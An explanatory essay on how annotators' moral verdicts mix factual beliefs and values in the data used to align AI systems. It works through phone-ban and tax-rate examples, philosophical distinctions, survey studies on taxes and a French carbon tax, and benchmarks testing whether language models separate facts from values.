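# Separating factual beliefs from values in moral judgment data for AI alignment

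## How a moral judgment combines beliefs and values

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Much of this work consists of asking people what they think. Developers and researchers ask survey panels, users, or annotators (people paid or recruited to label examples) moral questions. They use the answers to train a language model, test it, or write the rules it should follow.

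An answer such as "this is wrong" depends on both what a person cares about and what they believe to be true. Two people who care about the same things can give opposite answers if only one of them expects the act to do harm, and two people who care about different things can give the same answer. A developer who keeps only the answers cannot tell whether people share the same values, and may train a model on someone's mistaken belief, thinking it is a value.

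### How developers collect moral judgments

Elicitation means drawing out what people believe or value. The simplest method is a rating. In the survey for *Value Entanglement* (2026), people read descriptions of actions and rated them on a slider from −10 (very morally wrong) to +10 (very morally virtuous). For *Morality is Contextual* (2025), participants read 300 scenarios in which somebody breaks a moral rule and chose between Blame, Support and Neutral. The researchers told them that there were no right or wrong answers. That may be true of values, but the factual assumptions a participant makes about a scenario can be right or wrong.

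Comparisons of model answers are more common in alignment work. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on the subject and describes the usual method. A model produces two responses to a prompt, and a human rater, or another model standing in for one, picks the response that better fits the researchers' criteria. From many such picks, a learning system infers a reward function, a numerical score that it then tries to maximise. Some developers ask for more detail, as in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), for which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared the results with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and changed the Spec in some of the places where the two differed.

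Opinion surveys and interviews are less directly connected to the model. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans about their hopes and fears about AI. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 80,508 users and adapted its follow-up questions to their replies. Some people first asked for help with their email, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they said they wanted more time with their families. Public input can also be used directly in training. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers turned public input into a set of principles and fine-tuned a language model on them, which means they further trained a model that already worked. The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one that followed a developer's own principles.

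Smart and colleagues found that 79% of the 94 papers they reviewed in this area neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The first figure is uncertain, since two readers of the same paper agreed only about three times in four on whether it defined value, and the sample stops at 2024. They trace this use of preferences to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that an observer can infer what people value from what they choose. But that inference also requires knowing what the person believed when they chose, which the choice alone doesn't reveal.

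### Verdicts, factual beliefs and values

A *verdict* is a person's overall moral answer about a case, such as "wrong", "acceptable" or "A is better than B". A *factual belief* is something a person thinks is true or likely about the world, including the consequences of an act, whether or not they are right. A *value* is something a person considers good, fair or required, and the weight they give it, when the facts are held fixed. A verdict is *belief-driven* if changing the person's factual beliefs, but not their values, would change it.

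The word "moral" in the first definition should be read loosely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, dozens of philosophers spent decades trying to say what separates a moral judgment from a prudential, legal or religious one. Some required that it apply to everyone in similar circumstances, others that it override every competing consideration, and no proposal came close to consensus. It is therefore safer to count any answer an annotator gives to a moral question as a verdict, without first deciding whether the annotator's grounds were properly moral. Calling an answer a moral verdict also does not imply that it is correct.

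Decision theorists have a standard way of putting beliefs and values together. For each outcome that an act might have, they take the probability that the person assigns to it, multiply by the worth that the person puts on it, and add up the products:

score of an act = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × worth of the outcome)

If doing nothing scores zero, the person approves of an act with a positive score and disapproves of one with a negative score. The probabilities contain all the person's factual beliefs, and the worths contain all their values. This is the expected-utility model from economics, and 87% of the papers that Smart and colleagues read rely on some version of it. They object to it as a description of people, who have no single fixed scale of worth. The objection matters less if the formula is used only to show where beliefs and values each enter a judgment.

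### The phone ban

Suppose a school is considering a phone ban, and three annotators say whether they approve. All three assign preventing bullying a value of 10. The ban would certainly take away some of the pupils' freedom, and the annotators may differ about how bad that is. The ban's score is 10 times the probability that it prevents bullying, minus the badness of the lost freedom.

Annotator A gives the ban a 0.7 chance of working and puts the loss of freedom at 4. The score is 0.7 × 10 − 4 = +3, so A approves. B has the same values as A but gives the ban only a 0.1 chance of working, so the score is 0.1 × 10 − 4 = −3, and B disapproves. C is as pessimistic as B about the ban but puts the loss of freedom at only 0.5, so the score is 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 = +0.5, and C approves.

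| Annotator | Probability the ban works | Loss of freedom | Score | Verdict | Score if all accept 0.7 | Score if all accept 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 4 | +3 | approves | +3 | −3 |
| B | 0.1 | 4 | −3 | disapproves | +3 | −3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | approves | +6.5 | +0.5 |

A developer who looks only at the verdict column will group A with C and not with B. In the last two columns, A and B give the same verdicts. If a trustworthy trial persuaded all three annotators that the ban works with probability 0.7, all three would approve. If it persuaded them that the probability is 0.1, A and B would disapprove and C would still approve. So A and B's recorded verdicts differ only because their factual beliefs do, while A and C agree despite an eightfold difference in how much they mind the loss of freedom. A developer can't learn this from one label per item.

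A finer scale does not separate beliefs from values. In this example, a person approves whenever the probability that the ban works is greater than a tenth of the figure for lost freedom, so "approves" leaves a large region of possible beliefs and values. A slider narrows that region to a line. Person A gives a score of +3, but so would someone who thinks the ban has a 0.35 chance of working and puts lost freedom at 0.5, or someone who is certain that the ban works and puts lost freedom at 7. More items help only up to a point, because even an unlimited record of someone's choices cannot separate beliefs from values without assumptions about how that person thinks and chooses.

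Asking people to rate reasons as well as answers can leave the same ambiguity. Participants in OpenAI's study also rated criteria for a good response. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents these criteria as a dataset meant to show why people prefer one response to another. One prompt is about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, and one of its criteria is that the response should treat weaker incentives to work as a serious consideration. Someone could rate that criterion highly because they value work, but they could just as easily have no special feeling about work and expect the payments to make people quit.

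Anthropic's survey recorded some of the factual beliefs behind people's preferences about AI at work. For each of 14 workplace tasks, respondents said how well they thought AI could do the task today and how much AI involvement they wanted in their own job. Willingness to involve AI rose with its perceived ability, as we would expect if part of the reluctance came from beliefs about what AI can do. This isn't proof, since people who like AI may also rate its ability more generously. And on the tasks where respondents thought AI most capable, such as research and data analysis, nearly half wanted no AI involvement. Some of them may be expressing a value, while others may hold a different factual belief, for instance that their employer would use the tool to replace them.

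### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson drew a related distinction in moral disputes between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude, most fully in his book *Ethics and Language* (1944). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, as when one thinks their anniversary is in June and the other thinks it is in July. They disagree in attitude when their attitudes for or against something cannot both be satisfied, as when one wants to dine with music and the other wants quiet. Stevenson also describes a mother who does not want her son John to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway.

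Most moral arguments, in Stevenson's view, contain both kinds of disagreement. When a union wants higher wages and a company opposes them, they also dispute how far the cost of living has risen and whether the company could pay more and still make a profit. The moral issue remains open if they settle all these questions but still have different aims, and it closes once they agree on the raise, even if they keep arguing about the company's earnings. A and C are in the same position over the phone ban. They could vote together on a school committee and never find out that they disagree about whether the ban works. That agreement is enough for the committee, but a developer has to predict what A and C would say about the next case, perhaps a rule that lets teachers read pupils' messages, where the hidden difference may lead them to different judgments.

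Stevenson's distinction does not exactly match the one between factual beliefs and values. A and B have identical values but disagree in attitude, since one supports the ban and the other opposes it. An attitude towards a particular policy is closer to a verdict than to a value, because it already depends partly on the person's factual beliefs. In Stevenson's example of how little an outward act reveals, an onlooker watches a chess expert open weakly against a novice and cannot tell from the move whether the expert thinks it is strong or is being kind.

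In *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967), the economist Amartya Sen proposed a test for whether a value judgment rests on facts. Sen called a judgment "basic" for a person if no conceivable change in factual assumptions would make the person revise it. Someone who says that a rise in national income is an improvement can be asked whether they would still say so if the poor had become poorer and the rich much richer. If they would not, the judgment is non-basic. The same test can then be applied to the value judgment behind the first one. A person may oppose rapid growth of the money supply only because of a theory that it causes inflation, and may oppose inflation only because of a further theory about its effects.

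Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, highlights Sen's conclusion that a questioner can use this test to show that a judgment is not basic, but never that it is basic, because nobody has considered every conceivable set of facts. Sen was arguing against the economist Lionel Robbins, and asked how Robbins could know that a quarrel about the morality of charging interest must be about ends, as he had assumed.

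The phone ban shows the same thing. C still approves when the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.7, so over that range C's approval appears to depend only on values. At a probability of 0.04, C's score is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and C disapproves. Whether an answer counts as belief-driven therefore depends on the range of factual beliefs considered. Study designers have to choose that range, and it should preferably cover the beliefs people actually hold.

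### Where the distinction gives out

Many people do not judge acts by adding up outcomes, but they still need facts. Someone who holds that lying is wrong whatever the consequences has to know whether a statement is a lie. If a nurse tells a frightened patient that an operation is routine, an annotator who assumes that the nurse believes this sees reassurance, while one who assumes that the nurse knows better sees a lie. Both annotators may hold the same rule against lying equally strictly. Rules about consent also depend on facts, such as whether the patient agreed and what the patient understood. Sen's own example of a basic judgment is that killing a human being is never justified, and even a person who holds this has to find out whether a given act would kill.

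The formula can cover some of this if we treat "it is a lie" as an outcome, with a probability that the description fits and a weight for how bad lying is. It cannot capture absolute rules, because an infinite weight on lying would forbid any sentence with even a one-in-a-million chance of being a lie, and nobody follows such a standard. It also has trouble with people whose values do not convert into one another. *Beyond Preference in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that utility models neglect this possibility. An annotator may sincerely care about bullying and about freedom but be unable to say how much of one is worth how much of the other, in which case any numbers in the worth column are made up by whoever filled it in.

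A deeper difficulty is that some moral words both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call these words, such as "selfish" and "cruel", thick terms. "Bad" and "wrong" are thin terms, because they evaluate without describing much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out that a bad act can count as selfish only if the agent put herself ahead of others to some degree. Putnam bases much of his case against a sharp line between facts and values on thick terms. Someone who says that a child's teacher is very cruel is criticising him, but a historian who writes that a monarch was exceptionally cruel may simply be describing the reign.

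Some defenders of a sharp line between facts and values say that "cruel" combines a neutral description, roughly "causes deep suffering", with an attitude of disapproval. Putnam thinks nobody can supply the neutral description. Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop a great talent from developing may be extremely cruel without causing obvious pain. Putnam argues that to see what cruel acts have in common, a person must be able to adopt, at least in imagination, the evaluative point of view that the word expresses.

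Philosophers disagree about how much thick concepts prove against the fact-value distinction. Millgram, in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, also rejects the distinction but doubts that thick concepts are enough to refute it. Putnam's conclusion is milder than the title of his book suggests. He accepts separating facts from values for a particular purpose, but rejects the assumption that every statement must be one or the other. He compares the distinction to the old division between statements that are true by definition, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements of observable fact, such as "robins have feathers". Much of mathematics and theoretical physics doesn't fit comfortably into either group.

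Even the milder conclusion causes problems for data collection. "Victim" is also a thick word, or close to one, so annotators who read that someone is the victim learn that a wrong took place before they are asked whether one did. The phone ban example has the same problem, because "bullying" both describes and condemns. A may count leaving a classmate out of a group chat as bullying, while B counts only threats and insults. Part of the gap between 0.7 and 0.1 then comes from a disagreement about what is bad enough to be called bullying, and a dispute that looked purely factual is partly about values. The designer can avoid this without rejecting Putnam's argument. Putnam denies that "cruel" has a neutral equivalent that would fit every case, but a scenario has to describe only one case, so the designer can leave the word out and state who wrote what to whom. The question about the ban could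 likewise ask for the chance that it reduces threatening messages.

Rewording an item in this way does not help when observation cannot settle the disputed "fact". Two annotators can agree on every detail of how an embryo develops and still disagree about when a person begins to exist. The sentence "a person exists from conception" is phrased as a factual claim, and the people who affirm or deny it usually think they are saying something true. But no scan or experiment would resolve their disagreement, and for many of them the word "person" already means a being whom it is wrong to kill. Classifying the answer as a factual belief suggests that better information might correct it, while classifying it as a value suggests that the annotator sees it as a matter of weight or priority, which many would deny. It is better for designers to mark such an item as belonging to neither group than to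 force it into one.

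## How much moral disagreement comes from different factual beliefs

Nobody has measured what share of all moral disagreement comes from factual beliefs, and the share probably varies too much between issues for one figure to be useful. In France in 2019, much of the opposition to a proposed carbon tax rested on beliefs about what the tax would do. In the United States that year, Democrats and Republicans disagreed about income tax mainly because of their views on fairness and government, and much less because of their beliefs about the economy. A data collector who sees two groups disagree therefore can't assume that their values differ, or that better information would lead them to agree.

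### Informational assumptions

Developmental psychologists studied this question in the early 1990s. They used the term "informational assumptions" for what people believe about the world when they judge an act. Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb (1991), in *Judging social issues*, asked students about acts such as killing and rape, and about disputed matters such as abortion, homosexuality and pornography. The students largely agreed about killing and rape but split on the disputed matters. Those who gave opposite judgments also tended to make different assumptions, for instance about when a life begins.

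In *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments*, Wainryb (1991) examined whether people's moral judgments change when they are asked to assume different facts. Suppose someone approves of a father spanking his son because they think spanking teaches children to behave. An interviewer can ask them to imagine that it teaches nothing. Wainryb found that judgments tended to shift with the assumed facts, as they should if they depend on factual beliefs.

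These studies show that factual assumptions can affect moral judgments, but they leave several questions unanswered. Some of the assumptions, such as when a life begins, aren't clearly either factual beliefs or values. Imagining that something is true during an interview is also different from believing it. And psychologists still disagree about whether the assumptions shape the judgment or follow from it. Rationalists think that they help to produce a verdict, while intuitionists think that a quick emotional reaction produces the verdict and that people then look for assumptions to justify it.

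### Who is vulnerable to harm

One possible explanation for why American liberals and conservatives disagree about so many issues is that they have different values. The best-known version of this explanation is moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed. It distinguishes five moral concerns: care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and sanctity. According to the theory, liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives give weight to all five.

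Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026), in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, propose that both sides are concerned with harm and disagree about who is likely to suffer it. Kubin told PsyPost, for *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, that the two sides both care about harm "but just see it in different places". Over twelve studies, the researchers examined what they call assumptions of vulnerability, which are views about who is especially vulnerable to victimization, harm and mistreatment. The targets fell into four clusters:

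- the Environment
- the Othered, such as immigrants and racial minorities
- the Powerful, such as chief executives
- the Divine, such as the Bible or a church

Liberals considered the Environment and the Othered much more vulnerable than the Powerful and the Divine. They tended to divide people into groups of vulnerable victims and invulnerable oppressors. Conservatives played down the differences between groups and, according to Womick and colleagues, saw vulnerability as "more individual and evenly distributed". That wording allows for some difference between the clusters, but the University at Buffalo (2026), where one of the researchers works, says that conservatives see all the targets as equally vulnerable.

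The pattern could explain why two sides disagree about policing even if they dislike harm equally. Someone who thinks suspects are very vulnerable and officers are hardly vulnerable at all will want tight limits on the use of force. Someone who thinks both are vulnerable will worry that those limits could endanger officers.

Assumptions of vulnerability predicted moral judgments, charitable behaviour and implicit attitudes, which are automatic reactions that people may not report when asked. They also statistically explained the link between ideology and moral judgment, meaning that the link weakened once the analysis accounted for them, and they usually did so better than moral foundations. Womick and colleagues also changed people's assumptions experimentally and found that their moral evaluations changed too, so the assumptions can affect moral judgments. Neither result shows how much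 of the existing political disagreement would disappear if everyone agreed about vulnerability.

Defenders of moral foundations theory reply that people often see harm because they have already condemned the act. In Haidt's best-known example, people read about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with contraception and no ill effects. Many call it wrong, even after they run out of reasons. Harm theorists answer that these readers never believed the scenario's claim that the act was harmless.

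Moral foundations theorists also object that the harm theory stretches the word "harm". A person who says that burning a Bible does harm may be expressing what moral foundations theory calls a concern for sanctity. If a theorist can redescribe any moral concern as harm to a victim, the finding that everyone cares about harm does not show that everyone has the same values. This objection seems more serious to me for anyone collecting data, because two annotators who both say "I want to prevent harm" may want to prevent different things.

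### Whether vulnerability is a factual belief

Goya-Tocchetto, a co-author, concludes in the University at Buffalo's *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026) that the underlying values of liberals and conservatives "aren't that different to begin with". This follows only if a view about vulnerability is a factual belief. It clearly is in part, since evidence can show how often people assault chief executives, or how many coral reefs will die if the sea warms by another degree.

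But "mistreatment" and "victimization" are thick terms, like "cruel". Suppose two people agree that an undocumented immigrant has a 30% chance of deportation within five years. One regards deportation as mistreatment and says that the immigrant is highly vulnerable. The other regards it as fair enforcement of the law and doesn't count it toward vulnerability. The difference between their answers comes entirely from their values.

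The philosopher Nicholas Smyth makes a similar point in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance* (2019). He calls concepts such as "person" covertly moral because people apply them according to moral views they already hold. "Vulnerable" seems to be a partial case. It is close to neutral when it means "likely to be injured", but much less so when it means "likely to be a victim".

Disagreements in the Divine cluster are the hardest to treat as factual. People who disagree about whether burning a Bible creates a victim still agree that it burns easily. They disagree about religion and what deserves respect, which no experiment or statistic would settle. Disagreements in the Environment cluster are partly factual, but two people who agree on how fast a forest is shrinking can still disagree about whether a forest can be wronged.

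A survey could separate factual beliefs from values by first asking people to forecast how many of 100 farm workers without papers will be paid less than their agreed wages this year, and then asking how bad it is when that happens. If liberals and conservatives still gave different forecasts, part of their disagreement would be factual. If they gave the same forecasts and differed only on the second question, the original measure would have reflected values. Changing people's assumptions in an experiment can't replace this check, because a story about an underpaid worker may raise both readers' sympathy and their estimate of how common underpayment is.

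### Income and estate taxes

Economists have come closer to separating factual beliefs from values by asking about each step of people's reasoning. For *Understanding Tax Policy*, Stantcheva (2021) surveyed 2,784 US residents about income tax and 2,360 about the estate tax, a tax on wealth left at death. The samples roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and party, but had too many college graduates and too few Black and Hispanic respondents. People gave their views on policy and said how they thought others would react to higher taxes, who would gain and lose, what was fair, and how far they trusted the government.

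The survey follows a formula for the top tax rate that a person would choose. If we leave out government waste and any spillover from high earners to everyone else, it becomes:

preferred top tax rate = (1 − g) ÷ (1 − g + a × e)

Here *g* is how much the person values an extra dollar for a top earner, compared with an extra dollar for people in general. The term *e* is how strongly the person thinks top earners' incomes respond to tax. If *e* is 0.5, those incomes rise by 0.5% when the share that earners keep rises by 1%. The term *a* depends on how unequal top incomes are. If *a* is 2, the average income in the top bracket is twice the income at which the bracket starts.

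If *a* is 2, someone who gives top earners no weight (*g* = 0) and thinks they respond strongly (*e* = 0.5) wants a rate of 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. Someone who gives them half weight (*g* = 0.5) and thinks they respond weakly (*e* = 0.25) wants 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5), also 50%. A third person, with the first person's values and the second's factual beliefs, wants 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or about 67%. As with the phone ban, the first two people agree despite having different values, and the third shares the first person's values but wants a different rate.

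Even *g* depends partly on factual beliefs. A person who wants to reward effort will give top earners less weight if they think most of them were lucky. Stantcheva found that 78% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans put wealth down to a head start in life and not to greater effort. This counts as a fairness question in the survey, but what makes people rich is at least partly a question of fact.

Stantcheva used a Gelbach decomposition to find out what accounts for the gap between the parties. It starts with the difference between Republicans and Democrats in support for progressive taxes, after controlling for characteristics such as age and income. It then adds people's answers about each factor and measures how much of the difference disappears. A factor gets a large share of the difference if the parties differ on it and it is correlated with tax views when the other factors are held fixed.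 The table below gives Stantcheva's percentages for income tax. Its last column, which is not from Stantcheva, sorts the factors by whether they look like factual beliefs or values.

| What Republicans are more likely to think | Share of the party gap | Belief or value |
|---|---|---|
| The government deserves less trust and a smaller role | 23% | Both |
| Inequality is not a serious problem | 21% | Both |
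| High earners are entitled to keep their income | 21% | Value |
| Lower taxes on the rich benefit everyone | 8% | Belief |
| Higher taxes hurt the economy | 7% | Belief |
| Unexplained | 18% | Unknown |

Factual beliefs about the economy account for 15% of the gap, and an answer that clearly expresses a value accounts for 21%. Another 44% comes from answers that mix the two. For example, the inequality measure combines how much inequality people think there is with how much they mind it. Stantcheva concludes that the parties differ because of social preferences and views of government, not because they disagree about economic costs. The figures support that conclusion, but they do not show that values alone account for most of the gap.

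The role of values is clearer in the estate tax results. Of the gap, 27% comes from the view that taxing parents' estates is unfair, and 14% comes from the view that parents should be free to pass on wealth even if children then start out unequal. Only 4% comes from the belief that higher taxes hurt the economy.

These percentages do not measure how much of the disagreement factual beliefs cause. The share of variance explained does not either, since it measures only how well a set of answers predicts the spread in another answer. Suppose everyone chose a tax policy out of loyalty to a party and then adopted whatever economic belief supported it. The belief would explain 100% of the variance in policy views, but correcting it would not change anyone's view of the policy. Stantcheva notes that people's reasoning may follow from their party in this way, but does not settle the direction of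 causation.

The share of variance a factor explains can also understate its importance. A belief that everyone shares explains none of the variance, even if every verdict depends on it. Respondents in both parties thought that the wealthy would react strongly to changes in the estate tax, so this belief could explain little of the disagreement between the parties. Poor measurement also lowers a factor's share, because a vague question about economic effects will predict policy views less well than a precise question about fairness, whatever people's real reasons are.

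Stantcheva therefore ran an experiment with short instructional videos. One explained the possible economic costs of taxes, another redistribution, and a third combined the two. The video on economic costs made people more likely to think that taxing high incomes hurts the economy, but did not significantly change their support for progressive income taxes. The redistribution video raised support by about 23% of the gap between the parties, and the combined video by about 18%. For the estate tax, the redistribution and combined videos each raised support by roughly 30% of the gap.

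This is better evidence than the decomposition provides that beliefs about economic costs matter less than concerns about redistribution. But it doesn't cleanly separate facts from values. The redistribution video on income tax combined figures for the distribution of income with an argument that a dollar usually means less to a rich person than to a poor one. The video on costs described possible effects but not their size, so a viewer could accept all of it and still think the costs were small.

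A question's wording can also bring in a factual belief that its designer didn't mean to ask about. People who overestimated current taxes were less likely to want them raised, and their overestimates mattered more for their views on the existing system than for their views on whether progressive taxes are a good tool. Two people who want the same tax system will answer "should taxes be more progressive?" differently if only one of them thinks the current system is already that progressive. Stantcheva cites earlier work in which support for the estate tax rose sharply when people learned that only about one household in 1,000 pays it. An annotator's answer to "should this rule be stricter?" likewise depends on how strict they think the rule is now.

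### A carbon tax in France

*Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (Douenne and Fabre, 2022) reports a survey of about 3,000 people, representative of the French population, conducted in February and March 2019. The yellow vest protests had recently forced the government to abandon planned increases in its carbon tax. The survey described a new tax of €50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, which would add about €0.11 to the price of a litre of petrol. The government would return the money by paying each adult €110 a year. Only 10% of respondents approved of the tax, and 70% rejected it.

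Many respondents were wrong about how the policy would affect them. Douenne and Fabre estimated from household spending data that 70% of households would gain financially, because poorer households spend less on fuel than richer ones, even though fuel takes a larger share of their income. Only 14% of respondents expected their own household to gain. 20% thought the policy would benefit poorer households, and 17% thought it would be effective against pollution and climate change.

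People who dislike a tax may expect to lose money from it because they dislike it, so Douenne and Fabre needed to vary expectations at random. They showed people variants of a carbon tax that paid the revenue only to the poorest 20%, 30%, 40% or 50%. Someone at the 35th percentile of income had an equal chance of seeing the 40% variant, which would pay them, and the 30% variant, which would not. By comparing such people, the researchers estimated that being convinced of a personal gain raises the likelihood of accepting the policy by 50 percentage points. They also told some randomly chosen respondents that scientists agree carbon taxes work. Being convinced that the policy would cut emissions raised the likelihood of support by 40 points.

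These are estimates of causal effects, unlike the shares in the American decomposition, but they apply only to people whose beliefs changed. They also assume that eligibility for a payment affects acceptance only through the gain people expect. Someone left out of the payment might reject the tax because the exclusion seems unfair, and the method would then count a value as a belief.

Few people changed their beliefs when given new information. Respondents accepted bad news about the policy but tended to dismiss good news, especially if they already opposed the policy or felt close to the protesters. Their beliefs caused opposition and were also shaped by it. Douenne and Fabre (2020) estimated in an earlier version of the work, *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, that correcting the three mistaken beliefs would be enough to produce majority approval. The published abstract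 claims only that changing beliefs can substantially increase support. Both versions report that information alone convinced few people.

The French and American results are compatible because Stantcheva asked what separates two parties, while Douenne and Fabre asked why most people reject a policy. A mistake that nearly everyone makes can produce a large majority without causing much disagreement. Similarly, if most annotators share a false belief, the label they agree on can be belief-driven, even though developers often treat high agreement as a sign that a label is reliable.

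The timing of a survey also matters. In other polls taken before and after the protests, about half of French people accepted an increase in the carbon tax. Those polls didn't specify the increase, so the comparison is rough. Still, a developer who collected verdicts only in early 2019 could easily have mistaken a temporary reaction for a settled national value.

### The argument from non-moral ignorance

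Philosophers have discussed the same question because persistent disagreement makes moral realism harder to believe. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, and usually also that people can discover them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who noted that one person thinks something is good while another thinks it is bad, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature.

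Many moral realists reply that people often share moral principles and disagree only about the facts. Richard Boyd thought that agreement on non-moral questions would remove almost all disagreement about everyday moral issues. Ralph Wedgwood applies the idea to Aristotle, who defended some forms of slavery. On Wedgwood's reading, Aristotle falsely believed that non-Greeks were so mentally inferior that slavery was in their own interest, and people today can reject that belief on the evidence.

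Smyth thinks that different factual beliefs almost never explain the disagreements that should worry a moral realist. One problem is that a supposedly factual belief may actually be a moral one. In the twelfth century, the French abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could be human. But he was addressing Jews directly and demanding that they accept Christianity, so he must have thought they could understand him. He was condemning them for denying that Jesus was the son of God. Treating his doubt as a factual error about who is human would hide the moral disagreement.

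Smyth also objects that people often find their factual reasons after reaching a verdict. Someone who wants to exterminate cockroaches may say that they spread disease. If good evidence showed that they don't, the person would probably still want them dead, because the real cause is disgust. For the same reason, Smyth doubts that Aristotle's stated beliefs explain his support for slavery, and points out that Wedgwood gives no evidence that they do.

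Smyth supposes, for illustration, that intuition explains 75% of moral beliefs and factual beliefs explain the other 25%. The 75% is loosely based on Haidt's view that intuition produces the great majority of moral judgments. If we pick two opposing beliefs at random, the chance that both come from intuition is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, and the chance that both come from factual beliefs is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. Smyth concludes that non-moral ignorance would definitely explain only 6% of disagreements.

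The same arithmetic is less discouraging for a data collector. In the remaining 38% of cases, one side's verdict depends on factual beliefs and the other's doesn't. Smyth accepts that correcting that first side's beliefs may be enough to end the disagreement. On Smyth's assumption, then, at least one verdict depends on factual beliefs in about 44% of disagreements. The calculation also treats the two sides as independent, which is unlikely when they are arguing about the same issue. Both sides of a carbon tax debate may rely on forecasts, for example, while both sides of a dispute about blasphemy may rely on intuition.

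Smyth mainly discusses core moral beliefs, such as the belief that slavery is wrong, which people hold with strong emotion. Many of the questions annotators answer are less emotionally charged. Haidt allows that reasoning can produce a moral judgment when the first intuition is weak, so factual beliefs may matter more for a school phone ban than for slavery. Smyth suggests that readers ask themselves whether they would change their view on capital punishment if the other side were right about deterrence. Smyth expects that most would not, and pollsters have asked the public similar questions.

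## Errors that follow from recording belief-driven answers as values

One person supports the death penalty because they think it deters murder, and another because they think murderers deserve to die. A pollster who asks only whether they support it gets the same answer from both. If a developer stores both answers as values, the resulting model can go wrong when the facts change, when it talks to people who share a mistaken belief, or when it is asked a related question on which the two supporters would disagree. A developer who overcorrects can treat a real value as ignorance.

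### Carrying a verdict over to cases where the belief fails

Suppose most annotators in a study support the death penalty only because they think it prevents murders, and a developer trains a model on their verdicts. A user then asks about a country where careful research has found no deterrent effect. The annotators would oppose the death penalty there, but the model may still support it, because its training data linked approval to the death penalty and not to preventing murders. A reward function inferred from people with mistaken beliefs can fail in the same way.

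The usual test of a trained model won't reveal this error. Developers hold back some of the labelled examples and check whether the model predicts their labels correctly. But the same annotators labelled those examples while holding the same belief, so a model with the error can still get a perfect score. Finding the error requires changing the relevant fact in the prompt and comparing the model's answer with the one the annotators would give. If the annotators change their verdict and the model doesn't, the model hasn't learned that the verdict depends on that fact.

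We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that trains a model on verdicts that depend on a false belief and then corrects the belief. The nearest evidence is the *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models learn the value behind a person's choices or a surface feature that happens to accompany it. In one example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatment options, and by coincidence all of them are family doctors. An assistant that learns the value will recommend any doctor who explains things well, but one that learns the surface feature will recommend only family doctors.

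The benchmark contains such coincidences by design. A model first reads up to 40 choices that one user made between pairs of AI tools. The user might always prefer a tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The test question then swaps the styles, and the model must predict whether the user would choose an informal tool that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. If it predicts the informal tool, it has followed the value rather than the style. The values come from two established lists, the philosopher W. D. Ross's moral duties and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's basic human values. Crowdworkers helped select 20 surface preferences that most people would consider shallow.

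Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, none newer than April 2025. The models followed the value in 30% of about 105,000 answers, when guessing would give 50%, and every model scored below 50%. Showing them more examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the rate only to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

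The value and the surface feature predicted the user's earlier choices equally well, so it was impossible to tell from the examples alone which one mattered, and these rates do not show that the models reasoned badly. People who were told what the user valued expected the user to act on it in 91% of trials, but that task is easier than working out the value from a list of choices. In real data, values and surface features rarely coincide perfectly. The models also learned from examples in a prompt, not from further training, and newer models may do better.

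The benchmark tests surface preferences, such as a formal tone, rather than false beliefs. A formal tone only accompanies the user's value, whereas a belief about deterrence is part of the reason for the verdict. The low rates make it more plausible that a model would keep a verdict after its factual basis no longer held, but they do not demonstrate it.

Models also need to keep facts and values apart when a question makes clear which one it is about. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 697 pairs of people with identical qualifications but different demographics, such as race or gender. They asked each model who was likely to get, for example, a job interview, and separately who should get it. Since discrimination exists, a model can predict unequal treatment and still recommend equal treatment. Their measure was the share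 of "should" questions on which a model treated both people equally, minus the share of "likely" questions on which it did.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored +0.52, so both usually distinguished the two questions. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14. It often both recommended and predicted equal treatment, which suggests that it was answering a factual question as if it were a moral one. Another possible explanation is that a model may decline to predict discrimination out of ordinary caution. In 255 of the scenarios, the "should" prompt also told the model to select one person, and without that instruction GPT-5.5's score rose to +0.02. The scores also depend heavily on wording. Removing single words such as "should" or "likely" from a simplified prompt changed a model's average score by up to 0.46. The benchmark tests how models treat demographic groups, so it can't show whether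 they confuse annotators' beliefs with annotators' values.

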